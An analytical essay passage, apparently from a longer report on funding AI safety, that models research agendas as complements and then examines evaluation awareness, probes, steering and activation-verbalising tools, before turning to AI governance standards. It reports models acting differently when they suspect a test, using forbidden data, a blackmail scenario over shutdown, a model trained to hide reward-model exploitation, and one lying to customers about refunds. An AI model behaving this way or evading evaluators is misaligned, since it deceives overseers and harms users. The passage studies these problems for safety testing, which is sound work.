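S = (a·x^ρ + (1 − a)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on the first agenda, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The best split makes the last dollar equally valuable in each agenda, so a·x^(ρ−1) = (1 − a)·y^(ρ−1), which gives x/y = (a/(1 − a))^σ. The multiplicative rule is the case σ = 1. The table shows the results for a single funder who starts with two empty fields and gives the first agenda twice the weight of the second (a = 2/3).

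| Elasticity of substitution | Best split | Even split, as a share of the best result | Everything in the first agenda, as a share of the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no replacement possible) | 50 : 50 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59 : 41 | 97% | 0% |
| 1 (multiplicative) | 67 : 33 | 94% | 0% |
| 2 | 80 : 20 | 90% | 80% |
| Infinite (perfect replacement) | 100 : 0 | 75% | 100% |

The agendas are complements in every row except the last, yet the best split ranges from even to 80 : 20. In the table, someone who spreads evenly when they should have concentrated loses at most a quarter of the result, while someone who concentrates when each agenda needs the other loses all of it. This is an argument for breadth when σ is uncertain, but it depends on how much weight each agenda has. If the first agenda had 99% of the weight and the agendas were perfect substitutes, an even split would lose almost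 half the result. The argument also ignores thresholds, which can leave a funder who spreads a small budget with nothing.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, named two extreme cases. Under a weakest-link rule (the top row of the table), the community gets the smallest of the amounts its members contribute, as when each is responsible for one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, it gets the largest amount, as when many people try for a single prize and one success is enough. If a funder has a budget of 10 for two agendas, splitting it evenly is best under the weakest-link rule and yields 5. Under the best-shot rule, an even split still yields 5, but putting everything into one agenda yields 10. Debate and amplification seem closer to the best-shot case.

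Both patterns can hold in the same system. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on why some countries are so much richer than others, models an economy in which a problem anywhere in a chain of complementary inputs cuts output substantially. But consumers can easily substitute one final product for another, so total output depends disproportionately on the most productive sectors. A safety planner might similarly want to strengthen the weakest of several necessary steps, and fund the strongest of several competing methods for any one step.

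### Quality and the O-ring model

These formulas all measure effort in dollars, which assumes that twice the money always buys twice as much of the same thing. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, dropped that assumption. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks, each worker's skill q is the expected share of the product's value that survives that worker's task, and expected output is proportional to all the qs multiplied together. If a project needs six tasks to go right, lowering each task's probability of success from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the project's chance of success from 53% to 26%.

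Within one chain of tasks, quantity can't make up for quality. Kremer's examples are chefs, advertising copywriters and quarterbacks, where two mediocre ones can't replace one good one. If a necessary safety step is like this, doubling the step's budget to hire a second mediocre team achieves very little. The output elasticity of money in that step may then be low even though the step is essential, and under the α : β rule it should get a small share. An agenda's importance is therefore a bad guide to how much of the budget it should get.

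The model also suggests putting the best people together. Because the cross-derivative is positive, a firm whose other workers are excellent will bid the most for one more excellent worker, and in equilibrium firms hire people of matching skill. Suppose a funder has two projects, each with an interpretability step and an evaluation step, and four teams, two of which succeed at their step with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.5. If each project gets one good team and one weak team, the expected number of successes is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. With both good teams on the same project, it is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. Complementarity here is a reason to cover both agendas and to put the best people from both on the same project. A funder who spreads talent evenly across projects because of complementarity is mistaken, unless safety requires both projects to succeed, in which case the arrangement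 makes no difference.

Kremer adds a variant in which the tasks come in sequence and workers can spot a ruined item before wasting more effort on it. The most skilled workers then belong at the later stages, where a mistake destroys more accumulated work. (Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure; Rembrandt did the face and hands.)

### An attempt to put numbers on AI safety

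*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who divides money between research and influence. Research means the ability to make AGI go well if one had complete control over the system. Influence means the degree of control over how developers build it, through personal connections or policy. Together they determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. Users of the model choose how far research and influence can substitute for each other.

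Under the modellers' best guesses, research and influence receive roughly equal amounts in every scenario they report. When they changed one parameter to make the two perfect substitutes, nearly all the money went to research, because they assumed research was cheaper. When they made the two very poor substitutes, the funder had to spend quickly to acquire influence, which the safety community had much less of. The modellers stress that their inputs are guesses, and nobody has measured how substitutable research and influence are.

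Under the S-shaped curve, unlike the simpler formulas, it can be best to delay spending. A funder with only a tenth of the assumed $4 billion would do best to save at first and spend once it had enough to reach the steep part of the curve. This strategy is of little help to funders who expect AGI soon, and the modellers think it is rarely right to bet on AGI arriving late while believing it will arrive early.

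### Spreading money over substitutes

Even when agendas are substitutes, concentrating the budget isn't always best. The clearest example is the three layers of defence against extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing how many times money can halve each layer's failure probability. They don't specify how the number of halvings depends on spending, but they say specific formulas could yield valuable insights, and the simplest ones are easy to work through.

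Suppose there are two layers, and each dollar spent on a layer cuts its failure probability by the same proportion, so that p_i = exp(−k_i·x_i), where x_i is the amount spent on layer i. The joint probability of failure is then exp(−k₁x₁ − k₂x₂). The whole budget should go to the layer with the larger k, even though the failure probabilities multiply, because a dollar spent there always reduces the joint probability more.

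If returns diminish, with p_i = exp(−k_i·√x_i), k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, the funder should maximize 2√x₁ + √x₂. At the best split, the last dollar adds the same amount to this sum in either layer, so 2/√x₁ = 1/√x₂ and x₁ = 4x₂, which puts 80% of the budget in the first layer and 20% in the second. With a budget of 1, the chance that both layers fail is 10.7%, compared with 12.0% for an even split and 13.5% with everything in the stronger layer. The layers are still substitutes in absolute terms, so diminishing returns alone justify the split.

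Under the square-root formula, even a tiny budget should be split, because the first dollar in a layer always has a very large effect. The formula therefore can't explain why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spread only a large budget. A formula in which the first dollar has a limited effect, such as p_i = 1/(1 + x_i)^(k_i), gives the result they describe. With the same values of k, the stronger layer should get the whole budget up to a total of 1. Above that, the second layer should get some too, and a budget of 10 should be split into 7 for the stronger layer and 3 for the second. A small funder should therefore start with one layer when neither has any funding.

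They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out how layers affect one another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for instance, might slow the search for a treatment, so that a stronger response weakens resilience. They also acknowledge that it doesn't cover how to divide money between different risks, where counting halvings is no longer enough. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* shows that the value of a halving then depends on what the probability describes. If it is the chance of a single event, halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 does far more good than halving it from 0.01 to 0.005. If it is a constant annual rate, the first halving adds 2 expected years of survival and the second adds 100.

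### Estimating the elasticities

To use any of these rules, a funder needs to know what another 1% of spending on an agenda would do for safety overall. Complementarity makes this hard to estimate from the results of past spending increases. In their work on firms, the economists Susan Athey and Scott Stern tackled the difficulty of estimating the marginal effect of any one practice when practices occur in clusters (Klein 2007, *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*). If the companies with the best interpretability teams also have the best evaluations and the strictest release rules, comparing them won't show which of these made the difference.

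Past returns can also mislead. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a farmer who needs two workers to lift a lump of hardened magma. The first worker can't move it alone, so a farmer who judged the next worker by the last one would never hire a second. Campaigns against entrenched customs work similarly. Footbinding lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up, so anyone who measured results per dollar shortly before that point would have recommended ending the campaign.

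Côté and Steuwer discuss a remedy, the Shapley value, which averages a participant's contribution over all the orders in which the participants could have joined. Under this method, each of the two lifters gets half the credit. But the calculation requires the value of every possible combination of participants. Six safety agendas have 64 combinations, and nobody will ever observe more than a few of them. Côté and Steuwer doubt that donors have nearly this much information, and conclude that the best methods for ranking charities distinguish between them much less finely than people would like.

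Small experiments with the budget don't fully solve the problem either. Milgrom and Roberts point out that with strong complements, each change can make things worse on its own even when making all the changes together would make things better. They use this to explain why firms outside Japan often failed when they copied one or two Japanese management practices, while some that adopted many at once succeeded. Similarly, a funder who tried a little more evaluation work without the interpretability tools to support it might wrongly conclude that evaluations weren't worth funding.

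Under the multiplicative rule, moderate errors in the estimated elasticities reduce the result only slightly. If the true elasticities are 2/3 and 1/3, a funder who believes they are equal loses about 6% of the achievable result, and one who has them backwards loses 21%. Rough estimates are good enough to avoid the worst errors, provided the formula is about right and spending has not changed enough to alter the elasticities themselves. A commenter on *When causes multiply* gave another reason to stay closer to an equal split than the estimates imply, because the higher a cause's estimated value, the more likely that value is an overestimate.

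### When there are several funders

Cook and Corlouer assume a single funder who controls all the money, but real funders have to guess what the others will do. Suppose two donors have $30 million each to give to the earlier example's two agendas, which have $80 million and $10 million. If only one of them gave, that donor should give everything to the second agenda. If both do this, the agendas end up with $80 million and $70 million, and the result is only 3% lower than under the best split, which is $100 million and $50 million. If each donor expects the other to fund the second agenda and gives to the first, the totals are $140 million and $10 million, and the result is about a quarter lower than the best. One commenter on *When causes multiply* observed that the community is not one agent and would have to channel its money through some common fund to act like one.

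Complementarity also changes funders' incentives. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributors undersupply a public good much less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions simply add up, and undersupply it more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a person who holds back lowers the total for everyone, including themselves, whereas under the best-shot rule, a person who expects someone else to take the best shot can safely do nothing. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the prediction in the laboratory and strongly confirmed it.

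Their subjects moved in sequence, however, which removes the main hazard. Suppose one foundation funds only interpretability and another only evaluations, and neither kind of work is useful alone. If each expects the other to spend nothing, each is right to spend nothing, and both expectations come true. Both would gladly pay if they trusted the other to do so, so neither is free riding. A foundation that commits first, or promises a grant on condition that the other matches it, can get both agendas funded without either foundation having to pay for both.

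## How evaluations depend on interpretability

A behavioural evaluation poorly predicts what a model will do in use if the model recognises the test and acts differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", even when the model doesn't mention it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations of a certain kind but in only 1% of those it believes are tests, and it recognises four out of five tests. Its measured misbehaviour rate will be 2.8%. A model that misbehaves 2.8% of the time everywhere will get the same score, and repeating the test will never distinguish the two models.

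The gap can arise without scheming. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its testing report on that model, notes that awareness of a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles. The gap also doesn't always run in the same direction. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 35 open-weight models, which complied 18.0% of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it instead added that the situation was real. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that the size and direction of the effect depend on the model and the task. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed margin to every score.

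### Testers who distrusted their own results

The easiest way to spot evaluation awareness is to read the model's answer and its visible reasoning, the written steps it produces before answering. This works less well when a model recognises tests without mentioning them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared three Claude models before the release of Opus 4.6 in 2026. Anthropic published the results in the system card for that model:

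| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a possible evaluation during the test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks the evaluation out of two conversations, when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Identifies a single conversation as an evaluation, when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Of the three models, Opus 4.6 was the best at recognising the institute's tests and the least likely to say that it had recognised them. Someone who read only its answers would have concluded that the problem of models recognising tests was shrinking.

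Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested Opus 4.6, ran into the opposite trouble. It received one early version of the model on 24 January and another two days later. Preliminary tests turned up no egregious misalignment, but the model talked a great deal about the possibility of a test. Apollo judged that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. The summary that Apollo co-wrote for the card tells readers to treat its testing as evidence neither for nor against the model's alignment. (The two testers saw very different amounts of spoken awareness in the same model, presumably because they used different scenarios.)

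Fortune (2025) had earlier reported that Apollo couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Willison, a software developer, quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic says it withheld full results from three families of extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because it didn't trust them to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency.

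### Probes that detect the recognition

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to measure one property. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open-weight models from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt says the model is talking to a real user, and the other says it is talking to an AI evaluator. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's and averaging the differences over the pairs gives a direction v. The probe's score for a new prompt with activations a is a · v/‖v‖, which measures how far a extends along v.

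In all six models, the probe at the best layer separated test questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested.

That looks like silent recognition, but Heidari and colleagues also found that the prompts the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to draw a remark about testing. The correlation between probe scores and such remarks stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well as the probe. The probe may be detecting recognition that the models don't express in their output, or something else.

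Models may recognise evaluations by their format, since benchmark questions tend to look alike. Nayan and colleagues asked models to identify which transcripts came from evaluations, then repeated the test with prompts whose format gave no clue to their purpose. The AUROC of one of the better detectors, a version of Google's Gemma 2, fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance, so it had mostly been relying on format.

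The trend in evaluation awareness with model size also depends on how awareness is measured. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used probes on 15 models and found that awareness follows a power law in model size. Nayan and colleagues asked the models directly and found that a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to the AUROC, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17.

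Even a good probe for evaluation awareness detects only that a model recognizes a test, and the model may or may not act on that recognition. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes a direction in a small Llama model that detected test framing (AUROC about 0.81) but not deliberate underperformance.

### Steering that suppresses it

Testers can use a probe to identify which results to distrust. They can try to replace those results by steering the model to remove its recognition that it is being tested from its activations, then recording what it does. To check that this works, researchers need a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know.

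In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to behave differently during evaluation. They first continued the model's training on two sets of documents. One set described the model as using Python type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, during evaluation but not in deployment. The other described it as able to recognise that a certain cue always means a test. They then used expert iteration, which trains a model on the best of its own answers, to reinforce type hints in evaluation settings. The finished model wrote type hints more often in evaluations than in deployment.

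When Hua and colleagues added a steering vector to the model's activations, the model behaved in evaluations as it did in deployment. They had computed the vector from the original model, before the extra training that planted the habit, so the vector can't simply have encoded that habit. This matters because a real tester won't know in advance which of a model's habits depend on whether it is being tested.

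The experiment is unusually clean because the right answer was known. But it differs greatly from a safety test, because type hints are harmless and the researchers created the link between them and evaluations.

### What happened to the Claude models

Anthropic has tried steering on its own models before release. For Sonnet 4.5, its researchers worked with features, which are directions in the model's activations that they had matched to concepts. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model talked less about tests and in some cases misbehaved more.

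In one of the card's examples, the model had to train a content filter under competitive pressure, with a large set of user data marked "do not use" available. It normally left the data alone, but when the "fake or suspicious content" feature was suppressed, it used the data and stated that this broke the rules. In another, the model managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning villages downstream. It normally called the scenario a test and refused to take part, but with the feature suppressed it kept maximising production and described the health effects as a manageable trade-off.

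The overall effect was smaller than these striking transcripts suggest. Anthropic did not see more misbehaviour in any of the experiments than in the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. The researchers also used 1,000 responses to 100 prompts to check whether the features mattered when nobody interfered with them. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted good or bad behaviour only slightly better than chance.

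For Opus 4.6 the team made steering vectors from contrasting prompts. One vector contrasted an AI "undergoing testing" with an AI having a conversation, another fictional scenarios with real ones, and two used the prompts of Hua and colleagues. The team subtracted each vector at about the highest strength that didn't make the model's output odd. Only the testing-versus-conversation vector made much difference. It lowered how often the model said it was being tested and moderately raised misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated audits. The resulting rate of misbehaviour was higher than Opus 4.5's normal rate but lower than Sonnet 4.5's.

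Most of the increase came from the model helping users who wanted to do harm, or following harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Misbehaviour stayed near zero under every vector on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Scores on two sets of biology questions didn't change, so the researchers found no sign that the model had been withholding correct answers.

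Anthropic offers two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse somewhat more often in real use than in tests. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects bad actors, in which case it would do the same in real use and the unsteered scores are accurate.

The near-zero blackmail scores are also less reassuring than they look. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in words to check whether the model was still aware of being tested after steering. Steering had almost eliminated the model's remarks about tests and substantially reduced its unspoken recognition of them, but a good deal of that recognition remained.

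In the later system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model verbalises awareness of being evaluated significantly more than prior models did. Its internal representations also appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. So far, Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

### Putting activations into words

Probes and steering vectors have a common limitation, which is that a researcher must decide in advance what to look for. A newer method drops that requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May by a team at Anthropic, describes how to train a model to write out what another model's activations contain. It works as follows:

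1. Run the target model on some text and record its activations h at one layer and one token (a word or part of a word).
2. Give h to the verbaliser, a copy of the target model, which writes a short description of it.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, another copy of the target model with its later layers removed. It produces a guess ĥ at the original numbers.
4. Measure the error ‖h − ĥ‖², and adjust both copies to make it smaller on average.

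The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to h. The reconstructor has no other way to recover important information about h that a description omits, so the reward favours thorough descriptions.

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖²/E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The team's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the reconstructions made from the descriptions missed 20% to 40% of the variance.

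This procedure does not reward descriptions for being readable or true. When the team started from plain copies of the target model, the verbaliser produced nonsense. They therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4 before the main training. The two copies might still have learned to hide meaning in the choice or order of words. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The scores dropped only a little, which suggests that most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words.

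### What the method found in Opus 4.6

The team used these autoencoders in the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model reads that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, the model declined to blackmail Kyle and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

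They measured this more systematically by sampling 50 tokens from each response and counting the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. The method flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, which were real use, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

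Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the team checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test prompts to look more natural. These results support using the measure to compare evaluations, but a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. In the blackmail test, the measure showed less awareness than the model had expressed openly, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

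Some of the most useful findings were unrelated to evaluation awareness. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before anything in the text justified this. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

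In another case, testers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, as if it had come from the tool. An initial look at the model's internals found features related to deception. Tracing the computation gave a milder explanation: the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, relied on that result, and registered the mismatch only as it gave the answer. A behavioural test had found the problem, but without the internal analysis, testers might have recorded it as a deliberate lie.

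### Auditing a model with a planted flaw

The team also tested whether the method helps an investigator who doesn't know what is wrong with a model. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden aim in earlier work. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Researchers then trained it to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

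An AI agent then had to find the root cause. Agents could succeed without the training data, which earlier work on this model had depended on, using only conversations with the model and descriptions of its activations. A typical successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions that labelled this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks activations into a fixed set of features, didn't reliably help.

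The descriptions helped agents tie the model's odd behaviours to a common cause, but didn't help them find significantly more of those behaviours. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, did well without the descriptions.

### Invented details

The verbaliser's descriptions often contain false statements. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred over several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Longer training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

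Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure all this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. The claims that matter to safety testers are about what the model is thinking, and these can't be checked against the text. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer from a few hints that a scenario is a test, even if the target model hadn't. The team recommends looking for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

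Each description is also long, at about 500 tokens, so covering a whole transcript becomes impractical when the transcript exceeds about ten thousand tokens. Auditors therefore have to sample from the long transcripts common in real audits.

### Whether steering changes only awareness

The steering results depend on the assumption that suppressing awareness changes nothing else about the model. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested this on QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. They looked for neurons that behave differently in sentences where the model's reasoning mentions a test, and fixed those neurons at their usual values for other sentences. Fixing 5,000 neurons nearly eliminated mentions of tests. Fixing more also made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests.

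The natural conclusion would be that the model had refused because it thought it was in a test. Feng and colleagues split the drop in refusals into parts to see if that was right:

| Source of the drop in refusals | Share |
|---|---|
| Loss of the text about tests | 4–10% |
| Direct weakening of refusal | 48–57% |
| Reduced silent awareness, or other internal changes | 39–47% |

The middle row is troubling because many of the neurons that carry awareness of a test also push the model towards refusing, so switching them off weakens refusal regardless of any effect on test awareness. When the researchers kept the part of each neuron's output that promotes refusal and removed the rest, about half of the lost refusals came back, and the model still rarely mentioned tests.

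If a steered evaluation showed 10 percentage points more compliance and the same proportions held, about 5 of those points would come from damage done by the method. The steering technique of Hua and colleagues seems open to the same objection. When Feng and colleagues applied it to QwQ-32B on a set of harmful tasks, it reduced refusals but had only a weak effect on remarks about tests. The type-hint experiment couldn't have revealed this because it didn't measure refusal.

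Steering raised Opus 4.6's cooperation with misuse and left blackmail and sabotage near zero, roughly as expected if the vector had weakened refusal. Anthropic compared its vectors with random ones, but a random vector is unlikely to overlap with refusal, so the comparison can't show whether this happened. However, the drop was divided into shares for only one model, and up to 47% of it could still be a real effect of silent awareness.

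Treating evaluation awareness as a single quantity is also a problem. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sorted the reasoning of another open model, Qwen3-32B, by what the model thought the user was testing. The model refused 35% of harmful requests when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 43% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 80% when it thought the user was testing its safety. A steering vector that halves total awareness could therefore change behaviour a lot or hardly at all, depending on which kind it removes.

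Steering vectors also don't carry over reliably between models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four steering strategies from the Claude system cards on Kimi-K2.5. Only the contrast between fiction and reality worked, and it changed the model's harmfulness as well as its evaluation awareness. The same contrast had little effect on Opus 4.6.

### Models that notice the steering

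Steering also assumes that the model can't detect it. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained seven open-weight models to report when a vector had been added to their activations. Training raised the best model's detection rate from 7.9% to 95.5%, with no false positives when no vector had been added. A model that can detect steering could treat it as further evidence that it is being tested.

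The threat is some way off. Without special training, the models rarely noticed steering, and the trained ones missed nearly all vectors in directions unlike those they had trained on. Noticing the steering didn't help the trained models resist it, and they were easier to steer towards wrong answers than the originals. A tester can reasonably use steering today, but would be unwise to assume that it will work on a future model that has learned to look out for it.

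### More realistic tests

If a model can't tell a test from real use, steering isn't needed to suppress its recognition of the test. Realistic tests can therefore partly replace steering, and some take little work to create. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations. For instance, a formal chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that the plausibility of the task matters more than the realism of the surrounding scenario.

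Real records are better still. Anthropic took 9,000 past requests from its own staff's coding work, ran them again with Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage. But ordinary work rarely contains the situations that worry testers most, such as a chance to escape oversight, so testers have to invent them.

For such situations Anthropic itself doesn't regard interpretability as enough. In the Sonnet 4.5 card it argues that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not give confidence about its behaviour in the world, and that testers also need to watch it act in fully realistic scenarios. (When a user asked Opus 4.6 to help disguise evaluation prompts as real ones, it refused, on the grounds that this would undermine safety evaluations.)

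A tester who has written a realistic scenario still has to find out whether the model recognized it as a test. The tester can ask the model afterwards, which requires no access to its internals. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question may prompt the model to work out something it hadn't noticed at the time, and that a deceptive model might lie. Reading the activations avoids relying on the model's honesty. So interpretability substitutes for realistic tests when it is used to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, and complements them when it is used to check whether the model noticed.

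### Why interpretability needs flawed models

Interpretability also depends on evaluations. A method that claims to reveal hidden aims or beliefs can be scored only on a model whose aims or beliefs researchers already know, which in practice means a model with a planted flaw. Hua and colleagues could show that steering restored deployment behaviour because they had created the difference between test and deployment behaviour themselves. The auditing agents' reports could be marked right or wrong because researchers had built the hidden aim into Haiku 3.5.

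Work on that model also showed that the results depend on which layer is read, a weakness that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The descriptions revealed the model's knowledge of reward-model biases when the team read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located the relevant feature. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but never the idea behind them. Without such earlier research, an auditor of an ordinary model could easily choose the wrong layer and find nothing.

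Planted flaws are an imperfect substitute for natural ones. A habit that researchers instil with a few sets of documents may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually throughout training. The people who design evaluations usually build these flawed models, and they would make interpretability results more trustworthy by building more varied ones.

### "Need" or "benefit from"

How much an evaluation depends on interpretability varies with its result. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, it has the ability, whatever it believed about its situation. Behavioural tests can also reveal bad conduct without interpretability. Andon Labs ran Opus 4.6 in a simulated vending business and found, from the transcripts alone, that it had fixed prices and lied to customers about refunds.

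When a model that is good at recognising tests behaves well in one, the tester has to rule out that it did so because it recognised the test. Interpretability is one way to do that and a sufficiently realistic test is another, so it is too strong to say that evaluations need interpretability. That claim would also imply that interpretability can already rule this out, but even the best steering results leave the model with some awareness that it is being tested, and steering may also weaken refusal.

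Evaluations benefit from interpretability rather than depend on it, and that is all complementarity requires. A funder who paid for evaluations and neglected interpretability would still learn a good deal about what models can do and would catch some misconduct. But they would lose most of the value of a clean result, and the loss would grow as models got better at recognising tests without saying so.

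## How governance depends on technical standards and measurement

A rule about AI risk changes what companies do only if somebody can tell whether they have followed it. Suppose a legislature forbids the release of any model that would give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. To apply that rule, a regulator needs five things:

1. a defined risk, which settles what weapons and what kinds of user count
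2. a measurement, such as a trial of how much the model helps novices with laboratory work
3. a threshold at which the help becomes "substantial"
4. a verifier with enough access to run the trial, or to check the company's own
5. a consequence for failing, such as a fine or a blocked release

All five are required, so they complement each other, like detection and response in the earlier alarm example. A recent case shows what happens when one is inadequate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A regulator could not have based a fine on that finding,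 whether the imprecision was in the measurement or in the threshold.

In another case, the measurement had no enforcement attached. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. But participation was voluntary, and the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. If METR had found something alarming, it could have warned the companies but not stopped them.

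The worse a test is at distinguishing companies that follow a rule from those that break it, the larger the fine needed to enforce the rule. Let c be the cost of following the rule and F the fine. The test catches a company that broke the rule with probability d, and wrongly fails one that followed it with probability f. Following the rule then costs c + f·F on average and breaking it costs d·F, so the company follows it only if (d − f)·F > c. If c is $20 million, d is 0.5 and f is 0.1, the fine has to exceed $50 million. If d is only 0.15, it has to exceed $400 million. If the test fails both kinds of company equally often, no fine is large enough.

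*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, sorts the technical work that governance needs into six capacities: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation (turning principles into technical requirements) and monitoring of the wider AI industry. It lists unsolved problems under each. Most of the links above correspond to one of these capacities.

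### The EU's wait for standards

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the largest test so far of writing the law before the measurements. Apart from its bans, its strictest product rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but doesn't specify what that level is.

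Harmonised standards are supposed to spell out what terms such as "appropriate" mean in the EU AI Act. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the European Commission's request. Under Article 40, if a system meets a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies can prove compliance another way, but then they have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means and hope that the authorities agree.

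In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, including letting some drafts skip a separate final vote. They aimed to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026, but the high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had to comply before the standards were ready.

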